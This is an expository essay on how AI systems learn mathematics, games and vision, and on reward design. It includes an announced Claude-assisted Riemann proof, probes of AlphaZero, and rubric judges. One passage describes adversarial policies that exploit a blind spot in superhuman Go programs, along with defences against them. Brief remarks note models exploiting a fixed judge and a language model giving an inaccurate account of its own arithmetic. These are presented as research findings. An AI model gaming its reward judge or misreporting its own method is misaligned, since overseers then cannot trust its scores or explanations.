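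Alpöge writes in his note that he had the idea of combining two lines of thought from a simpler setting, and that he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the primes. This led him and Claude to chains of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero. Claude proposed using a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or about a million lifts if X is a trillion. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of contributions from Claude that left him in awe, and he expects it to astonish other mathematicians. He adds that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

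The chains give an upper limit, close to √x, on a weighted sum over the primes. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) describes the remaining steps as well understood. A zero with real part above ½ would push the sum past this limit, so no such zero exists. The zeros in question are symmetric about ½, so none has real part below ½ either.

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The comparison fits Alpöge's account, but it is hard to say how much Alpöge's direction mattered. According to Anthropic, Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis earlier in 2026, although the attempt led to a new result about the zeta function. Alpöge's direction may have made the difference, or the model may have improved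 in the meantime.

### Old ideas and new ones

On 6 October OpenAI had announced a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, the weaker statement that the real parts of all the zeros are below some fixed number less than 1. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, never expected to see even this proved in his lifetime. He told Hindustan Times that the proof used many things people had "toyed with" but hadn't had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. At first glance, he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients" and was a very big leap forward.

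His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the Riemann proof was conceptually new and how much relied on existing techniques. Many mathematicians had expected a proof to require new theories. Understanding AI reports that Tao had said in March that it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas.

Early evidence suggests that the argument connects familiar subjects in a new way. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Rubinstein's outline of the argument links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, both of which mathematicians have studied for well over a century. A central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by very high powers but can't be very large. For instance, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ is either 0 or at least 1,024 in size. Divisibility thus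 partly replaces the repeated zeros that Stepanov used. The chain of √X lifts, however, seems to be new. Rubinstein's 265-page draft relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove, so mathematicians may find more new ideas in the parts nobody has written out.

### How much came from human mathematics?

AlphaTensor and DiscoRL relied least on recorded human work. Neither learned from human examples, and both worked on problems where even a poor attempt gets an informative score. AlphaProof started from human-written proofs, and its 80 million statements were translations of problems people posed. AlphaEvolve used a language model trained on an enormous amount of human code.

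The Riemann proof drew far more on human mathematics. Claude had learned from the mathematical literature, and Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the final argument took up 6.6 per cent of the original code. The rest consisted of tools for that argument, many of them established theory that Mathlib lacked. A system that had never seen this theory would have had to invent it, which no existing system can do.

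But Claude can't have copied the proof, because no earlier proof existed. The literature contained the separate tools and 167 years of failed attempts, so a model that only continued mathematical writing in the usual way would more likely have produced another failed attempt. Claude learned the tools by imitation, but it had to combine them in a way no mathematician had.

The exact check served different purposes in the two kinds of system. AlphaProof's reward was the result of Lean's check, so the check shaped what the program learned. Alpöge's note describes the Lean code as a formalisation of an argument that he and Claude had already worked out, so the check was mainly useful for confirming that argument, which mathematicians would probably otherwise still be examining for errors.

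## How do the learned methods differ from human ones?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis combined familiar tools in a way no mathematician had tried. Machines can also depart from human methods in less visible ways, because an evaluator scores only the result. A program may match people in its answers, its errors, or the steps it takes, and a match in one doesn't guarantee a match in the others.

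A schoolchild and a pocket calculator both give 56 for 7 × 8, but the child remembers the product while the calculator computes it by adding binary numbers. A child who gets it wrong is likely to say 54 or 63, which are nearby entries in the multiplication table, while a faulty calculator could show anything. Shared errors are better evidence of a shared method than shared right answers, because every working method gives the right answer and there are many ways to be wrong. Looking inside the system gives the most direct evidence, but this is difficult with neural networks and even harder with people.

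### What AlphaGo Zero learned about Go

The most famous inhuman move in Go is the 37th of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, pressing down on one of Lee's stones. Players had long thought that this gives the opponent too much territory along the side. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. It could estimate this because it had learned from human games, but its search favoured the move anyway.

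AlphaGo Zero matched professionals' moves slightly less often than a network trained on human games but played better, so Silver and colleagues suggest that its strategy may be qualitatively different from human play. The agreement rate alone can't settle this, because two strong players will often choose different moves when several are about equally good.

The order in which it learned is more revealing. After three hours of training, it focused greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. In the corners, it favoured a weak move at 10 hours and a sequence common in professional play at 47 hours. It later preferred a variation unknown to professionals.

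AlphaGo Zero came to understand *ladders* late in its training, though people learn them among their first lessons. A player captures a group of stones by filling its last *liberty*, or neighbouring empty point. In a ladder, one player keeps reducing a fleeing group to a single liberty, and the chase zigzags across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured, or reaches a friendly stone and escapes. A beginner can trace the path because every move is forced. Ladders are probably hard for a network because the outcome can depend on one stone at the far side of the board, dozens of moves ahead. KataGo, a later program that learned in much the same way, has a hand-made input marking the stones that a ladder could capture.

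The historical record suggests that human knowledge of go openings was at least partly right before AlphaGo. Ke Jie, the world's top player at the time, was more pessimistic after losing to it in 2017, saying that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and grouped the openings into families by their first two moves. The main families stayed the same after AlphaGo, even though professionals now study with programs that taught themselves and would have reason to drop an opening the programs rated badly. Beheim takes this to mean that people and machines arrived at similar openings independently.

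Two moves describe a game only coarsely, and players may keep some openings out of habit. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. When researchers replayed 300 years of human games, they found that players' moves increasingly matched those a program like AlphaGo Zero would choose. Copying may explain the steep rise since 2017, when such programs became public, but not the earlier rise.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

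In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether AlphaZero's chess network contained information about concepts that people use, such as king safety, *mobility* (how freely the pieces can move), or whether a player can capture the enemy queen. They took some definitions from the hand-made scoring formula of an old version of Stockfish and wrote 116 more themselves.

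McGrath and colleagues used *linear probes*. For a given position, each layer of the network produces 16,384 numbers. A probe predicts the value of a concept from a weighted sum of these numbers, and its training favours using few of them. Its score, r², is 1 if it predicts perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. A probe is deliberately too simple to work out much chess by itself, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already computed most of the concept. The researchers also ran probes on the raw board to see how much the network added.

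For Stockfish's overall score, r² was very low early in training, began to climb after 16,000 training steps, and passed 0.75 in the middle of the network by 64,000. Many other concepts appeared at around 32,000 steps, when the program's choice of openings also changed rapidly. A second training run gave similar results. AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on material (the pieces each side has) at first, and on king safety and mobility only much later. Chess teachers usually introduce these ideas in a similar order.

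AlphaZero ended up playing many of the same first moves as people, in roughly the same proportions, but its choices developed differently. In recorded human play, almost everyone advanced the king's pawn at first, and the range of opening moves later broadened, whereas AlphaZero started with every move about equally likely and then narrowed its choices.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues add that the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the concept. Some of the probe's errors are still informative. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search plays out exchanges of pieces before applying its formula, so the formula never has to evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange.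 AlphaZero's search may stop mid-exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The two programs need somewhat different concepts because they search differently, and people, who search far less than either, presumably need different concepts too.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, find more divergence. In another network that plays at grandmaster level, they could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations", which may be too strong. McGrath and colleagues also found that some concepts, such as threats, became harder to detect in later layers, but they suggest that their network may already have used the information or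 stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probing for human concepts can't find ideas that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore started from AlphaZero's own choices. In a given position, its search prefers one line of play and rejects others. They looked for a direction v in the network's internal numbers such that, at each step t,

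v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

where z⁺ stands for the numbers along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. In other words, the preferred plan has more of some quality v than the alternative. Many directions satisfy this, so they chose the one that uses the fewest numbers.

Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar. To test whether a direction represented a concept worth teaching, Schut and colleagues took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They then kept only concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from the patterns in grandmasters' games. This test of novelty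 is mathematical, so a concept that passes it may still resemble something a chess teacher could describe.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first attempted a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no explanations in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

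| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

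In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, which provoked Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Combining them here is new and goes against the usual advice to develop quickly and keep the queen.

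### Do image classifiers see as people do?

AlphaZero learned without human games, whereas networks trained on ImageNet learned from labels that people had chosen. Those labels determined only the answers, not how the networks reached them. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures whose shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 43 per cent for AlexNet.

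Texture is often enough to recognise an ImageNet photograph, so a network could score well without learning much about overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of various paintings, which made texture useless for identifying the objects. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time. The network could already have learned to use shape, but its original training rarely required it.

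To compare errors, Geirhos and two colleagues introduced a measure called *error consistency* in 2020. If two observers are each right on 80 per cent of pictures and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of them. The measure shows how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

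If the two observers agree on 84 per cent of pictures, and chance alone would produce 68 per cent agreement, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means their errors coincide only as often as chance would predict. People tended to fail on the same pictures as other people, and networks on the same pictures as other networks. κ between people and networks was barely above zero, even when they were equally accurate.

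Networks also use patterns that people can't see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They took small photographs in ten classes and changed each one very slightly until an existing network assigned it to a different class chosen at random. The network might now classify a picture of a dog as a cat, though it still looked like a dog to a person. The researchers labelled each picture with its new class and trained a new network only on these pictures, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. The new network still classified 63 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, when guessing would get 10 per cent.

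The new network can only have learned this from the faint changes, so similar patterns must occur in real photographs of cats and help to identify them. The objective rewards using these patterns just as it rewards using whiskers. A person would object to relying on the patterns because a tiny change to the picture can reverse them, but the objective doesn't penalise that.

Newer networks look more human on some of these tests. In 2023, a Google model with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture 87 per cent of the time. Tom Burgert and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture* that the original experiment was misleading because it forced a choice between conflicting clues. When they instead removed one kind of clue at a time, they found that the older networks relied mainly on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear, and that newer designs relied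 on them less. If they are right, the older networks differed less from people than they seemed to, though they still didn't use the overall shape as people do.

However, better recognition doesn't reliably bring networks closer to human vision. In *Better Artificial Intelligence Does Not Mean Better Models of Biology* (2025), Drew Linsley and colleagues compared many networks with the behaviour and brain activity of people and monkeys. The resemblance grew as networks improved, then levelled off, and on some measures fell as accuracy approached or passed the human level. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues brought networks closer to people by training them further to match human judgements of which objects are alike. This required additional data about people because the labels had not been enough.

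### Adding numbers on a clock

Vision networks are too large for anyone to trace their full method. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues traced the full method of a much smaller network. The network had to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and was given only the correct answers to learn from. It memorised those answers first, and much later in training it began to answer correctly for pairs it had never seen.

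A 12-hour clock uses the same kind of arithmetic. Seven hours after 8 o'clock, it is 3 o'clock. A person would probably add 7 and 8 to get 15, then subtract 12. The network's method, applied to this smaller problem, treats each number as an angle, with 30 degrees to the hour:

- 7 becomes 210°, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5
- 8 becomes 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87

It then combines these using identities from school trigonometry:

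cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

An angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock. To find the answer, the network scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between c and this result. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. The network never subtracts 12, because a full turn around the clock returns to the same position.

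On a single dial with 113 numbers, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so the network used five dials that turn at different speeds. On a dial where each unit moves the hand 14 places, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands next to the right one, because 8 × 14 = 112, one place short of a full turn. That answer scores 0.998 on this dial but −0.99 on a dial where each unit moves the hand 35 places. Adding the scores from all five dials gives the right answer a clearly higher total than any other.

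Nanda and colleagues went beyond probing and found that removing one of these components made the network worse, while removing everything else didn't harm it. This showed that the network used this method, which nobody had given it. The method is unlike the one taught in school, though anyone who can read a clock can follow the idea. Training can also find other methods. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that fairly small changes to the network's design led it to a different algorithm for the same sums.

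Training a model on human text doesn't guarantee that it will use human methods either. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the sum, another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. It had learned that explanation from human text but had developed its own method of adding during training.

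### How superhuman Go programs lose

In Go, an unfamiliar method led to a weakness that people could exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the *adversary*, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary trained against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it could consult KataGo's network while searching to predict the replies. Its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo well above human level, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

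The adversary played Go badly and lost even to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo left the ring undefended until the adversary could capture all of it. A person can see the danger by counting the ring's liberties. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help, the Financial Times reported in 2023. The trick also worked on other superhuman programs.

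Von Neumann's theorem guarantees that a perfect strategy for such a game can't be exploited, and self-play is supposed to approach one. But KataGo had trained almost entirely against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot never builds the ring deliberately. The mistake therefore doesn't lose games in training, so training doesn't correct it.

Adding the missing experience has not fully solved the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already begun to start a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. KataGo then resisted the original adversary very well, but a new one beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason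 and the rules then forbade it to recapture. That adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations per move, which is enough for superhuman play.

Tseng and colleagues then spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against each new adversary and a new adversary against each improved KataGo. The final version reliably beat the earlier adversaries when it searched enough. But a fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing power, used another form of the ring to win 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind language models, to test whether convolution caused the weakness. The new program played at professional level but lost to the same kind of attack, so they suspect the cause is self-play itself rather than convolution.

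The defences helped somewhat. Attacks became harder when KataGo searched more, and attackers won less often. However, KataGo still didn't learn the general idea that a ring of stones needs liberties like any other group. The successive versions of the trick look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to stop, but KataGo had to learn almost every version separately, after many examples of each.

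This comparison is somewhat unfair to the programs, because nobody can play millions of practice games against a human champion who never learns from them. Attackers who could might find human blind spots too, and optical illusions suggest that people have some. Still, Pelrine's games show that the weakness matters in ordinary play once someone knows about it. KataGo's average strength didn't reveal the weakness, because people rarely play in the way that exposes it.

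### What human players learned

Human players have also gained from the programs' unfamiliar methods. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo to estimate each move's chance of winning and compare it with that of the best move the program could find. By this measure, the quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017.

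To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game on record. Such departures naturally come later as the record grows, but after 2016 they began to come sooner as players experimented more. Novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the quality index before the programs arrived, and only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

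The Go players' improvement is hard to explain by memorisation of the programs' moves alone. About 60 per cent of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of those moves improved too. Their play also improved after move 20, by which point 99 per cent of games have reached a position with no precedent to memorise. Some of the improved moves may still have been a program's second or third choice, and KataGo's ratings may be slightly skewed because they tend to favour players who have learned to evaluate positions as it does.

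The timing doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but a natural experiment in South Korea supports the idea. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study in which Go players who were serving in the army and had no access to the new programs didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. In another study it cites, younger professionals gained considerably more than older ones.

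Beheim agrees that players improved but finds the effect on openings modest. The mix of first and second moves changed abruptly in 2018, then went back to changing at about its earlier rate, and no new family of openings appeared. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, because a game can begin with two familiar moves and become unprecedented by the tenth. Professionals mostly kept the openings they had developed over the twentieth century and changed how they continued from them.

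## Which goals resist being stated as a measure?

Shin and colleagues could measure Go players' improvement because every game has a winner and a program can estimate how each move changes the chance of winning. Nobody can measure a novelist's progress that way. A goal may be hard to state as a measure because rewards of the usual form can't express it, or because nobody knows how to write a program that computes the score.

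### What a reward can express

Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, from 2004, is that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues examined this for *Markov* rewards, the standard kind, which depend only on the current state and action. They proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

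One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are exactly those that act differently in the two states. Suppose a gardening robot goes back and forth between a left and a right flower bed, planting either red or white flowers at each visit. The owner wants one bed of each colour and doesn't care which is which. Let the robot earn a for red on the left, b for white on the left, c for red on the right and d for white on the right. Each round trip then earns:

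| Left bed | Right bed | Reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | White | a + d | Yes |
| White | Red | b + c | Yes |
| Red | Red | a + c | No |
| White | White | b + d | No |

The two acceptable policies earn a + b + c + d between them, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earned more than either unacceptable one, their combined reward would be higher. The totals are equal, so no choice of a, b, c and d works. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, doesn't help, because it only multiplies each bed's rewards by a constant.

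The same problem arises if a robot on a grid may walk in any direction as long as it never turns, and the state is just its position. Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small worlds, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The designer still has to know the environment, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

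Letting the reward depend on history removes the obstacle. The gardening robot could earn 1 whenever it plants a different colour from the one it planted last. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 on every visit after the first, and the other two earn nothing.

This works much more generally. If u(h) is how good a history h is, let the reward for each step be

r = u(history after the step) − u(history before it)

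If a robot's successive histories are worth 0, 3, 2 and 7, its rewards are the changes in value, 3, −1 and 5, which add up to 7, the value of the final history. But the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and a real agent or its designer may be unable to keep track of it all.

Designers often avoid this problem by including enough of the past in the state. A language model's state is the whole text so far, so DeepSeek could reward R1-Zero for any property of a complete solution. The proof therefore shows the risk of leaving information out of the state more than it shows a limit on what reinforcement learning can do.

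### Which goals fit into one number?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible histories with a probability for each. A Markov reward can express the ranking if it meets five conditions, and only then:

- Any two prospects are comparable, so one is better or they are equally good.
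- The ranking never goes round in a circle. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Mixing in the same third outcome doesn't change a preference. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
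- Adding the same event to the start of two histories may shrink the difference in their value by a fixed proportion, or leave it alone, but may not change it in any other way.

The first four conditions come from von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and they are enough for a reward that depends on history. If the fifth also holds, the reward doesn't need to depend on history. The flower beds violate the fifth condition because the first planting reverses the preference for the second. White on the right is better than red after red on the left, but worse after white on the left.

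Some real goals break the other conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice. Suppose a city planner can't rank a new park against shorter hospital queues. If the planner thought them equally good, making the park slightly bigger would make it the better option. If the planner still can't choose, the two options are probably incomparable, which breaks the first condition. A reward has to give each option a number, so writing one down means deciding how the options compare, which the planner had not done.

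Limits on risk break the third condition. Suppose a delivery company wants as much profit as possible with at most a 1 per cent chance of an accident. Plan A earns £5,000 with a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident, and plan B earns £10,000 with a 1.6 per cent chance. The company chooses A, because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the vans go out at all. Plan A then earns £2,500 on average with a 0.25 per cent chance of an accident, and plan B earns £5,000 with a 0.8 per cent chance. Both are within the limit, so the company switches to B, even though the coin toss added the same chance of the vans staying in to both plans. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits can also break the fourth condition.

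The company could instead put a price on accidents. If each one cost £500,000, plan A would earn the higher reward with or without the coin toss. But a price doesn't guarantee that the risk stays below 1 per cent, because a riskier plan could still earn the higher reward if it were profitable enough. Laws and safety rules often set limits, so a designer who replaces a limit with a price has changed the goal.

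If a goal breaks these conditions because its preferences are circular, it seems reasonable to call it irrational and change it. That seems much less reasonable when the goal belongs to a company that must obey a legal limit. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would keep using rewards, but they want designers to know which goals a reward can't express and to consider other ways of stating those goals.

### "Reward is enough" and the reply

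In 2021 Silver and Sutton, with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, went further in *Reward is enough*. They proposed that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. In one of their examples, an agent earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. The reward is simple, but the world is difficult enough that collecting more pebbles might require the agent to recognise them, learn how tides move them, make tools, persuade people to help, and eventually run a pebble company.

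Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the assumption that reward is a single number. Silver and his colleagues had written that one number can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting can miss good compromises. Suppose one route scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a third scores 4 for both. If speed has weight w and comfort 1 − w, the routes' combined scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third route, even if every passenger would prefer it.

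A different formula, such as taking the lower of the two scores, would select the balanced route. But the lower of two totals isn't generally a sum of rewards for separate steps, so the reward would again have to depend on history. Some rankings can't be expressed as a single number. If safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties, no gain in speed can make up for even a small loss of safety, which breaks the fourth condition.

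*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) examines goals stated with several rewards. Its solution to the two-state problem can be applied to the flower beds by counting white plantings, with each visit given 0.9 times the weight of the one before. A robot that always plants white scores 10, one that never does scores 0, and one that plants white in a single bed scores about 5.3 or 4.7, depending on which bed it visits first. Requiring a score between 2 and 8 therefore accepts all the right policies and no others. This takes two rewards, one for each limit, but no memory.

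Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals, which have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, whose importance changes with circumstances. Defenders of a single reward can reasonably reply that evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced animals with all these drives. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one reward could develop several internal objectives in the same way, but they think it more practical for designers to build them in. They add that an agent which learns about its objectives separately can adapt quickly when priorities change and can explain which trade-off it made, both of which are hard for an agent that has seen only the objectives' weighted sum.

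They are also right that *Reward is enough* gives little help with choosing a reward. Even if we can describe a squirrel as maximising its survival, that doesn't tell us how to build a reward that would produce one. The paper uses the example of collecting pebbles to show that almost any reward might lead to intelligence. But someone who wants a useful assistant needs a particular reward, and nobody can write one down for most of what people ask of an assistant.

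### Judges in place of an exact score

No program judges prose or advice perfectly. If one did, a language model could train on its scores just as R1-Zero trained on correct answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4 per cent of real language-model use is open-ended in this way, including creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanations.

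The earliest widely used substitute is a *preference model*, a network that learns to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. It gives output A a score r(A) and output B a score r(B), and predicts that a rater will choose A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the network gives two texts scores of 2 and 1, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that a person will choose the first. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit thousands of recorded choices, and its score then serves as the reward. *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models for open-ended writing, traces the approach from work on text generation in 2019 and 2020 to work on following instructions in 2022.

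An earlier experiment shows most clearly that raters need not demonstrate anything. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of short clips and said which looked more like a backflip, about 900 times in under an hour. Reinforcement learning found the movements using only these comparisons. No one wrote a formula for a backflip or could have shown a one-legged robot how to do one.

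Preference models need many comparisons, and they often learn to favour superficial features such as length or formatting. A *rubric* states the standard openly, as a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question. In one version of their method, another language model decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is

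(total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all the items)

Essential rubric items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and mistakes to avoid 0.9. Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain has one item of each type. An answer sends the person to hospital (essential), avoids suggesting a dangerous drug (mistake to avoid) and is suitably reassuring (optional), but doesn't list the warning signs (important). It gets 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. An exactly checkable problem is the special case where the rubric's only item is "the answer is correct".

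Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training a small model to answer health questions. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark for which doctors had written the rubrics:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A model judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
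| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

In all three rubric versions, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. Training the model to imitate the experts' answers did worst. Turning those answers into criteria and letting the model find its own way to meet them helped much more.

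The comparison somewhat favours rubrics, because the test also used them and the same language model judged both the training and the test. Some of the gain may come from learning that judge's preferences. But in a separate experiment on science questions, training with rubrics also improved scores on a multiple-choice test, where a judge's preferences matter much less, by up to 7 per cent over training on a judge's plain marks. However, rubrics written without reference answers did only 0.3 points better than a plain mark with a reference answer, so much of the benefit came from the expert knowledge in the references.

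Motwani and colleagues trained without a stronger judge or human ratings by relying on the fact that a model can judge stories more easily than it can write them. When a model wrote several stories and picked the best by comparing them in pairs, a stronger model judged its choice better than a single attempt more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger of the two models they tried.

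Their method trains a model with 4 billion weights, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. For each criterion, the judge compares every pair of stories in a group, and a story's reward is the share of the other stories it beats. Every 100 steps, training adds a new criterion, which counts for half of the reward while the earlier ones share the other half. Comparing in pairs helps because a judge that scores stories one at a time may give them all 7 out of 10, and the model can't learn from identical scores, just as it can't learn from a group of mathematics answers that are all wrong. *Open Rubric System* (2026) recommends comparisons for the same reason. Adding criteria gradually helps because a model can learn to exploit a judge whose standard never changes.

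People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time. On a fiction benchmark judged by a model, it beat the original in 73.9 per cent of comparisons, while a model trained on a fixed rubric did so in 57.5 per cent. On a second writing benchmark, the two trained models scored almost the same, 80.9 and 80.3, against 77.0 for the original. The human result is the most convincing because those people's judgments were not used as the reward, so the model could not have learned to exploit their particular tastes. But it shows only that training improved a small model, which is far from showing that the model can write a good novel.

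*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining checkable answers with rubric scores did better than using either alone.

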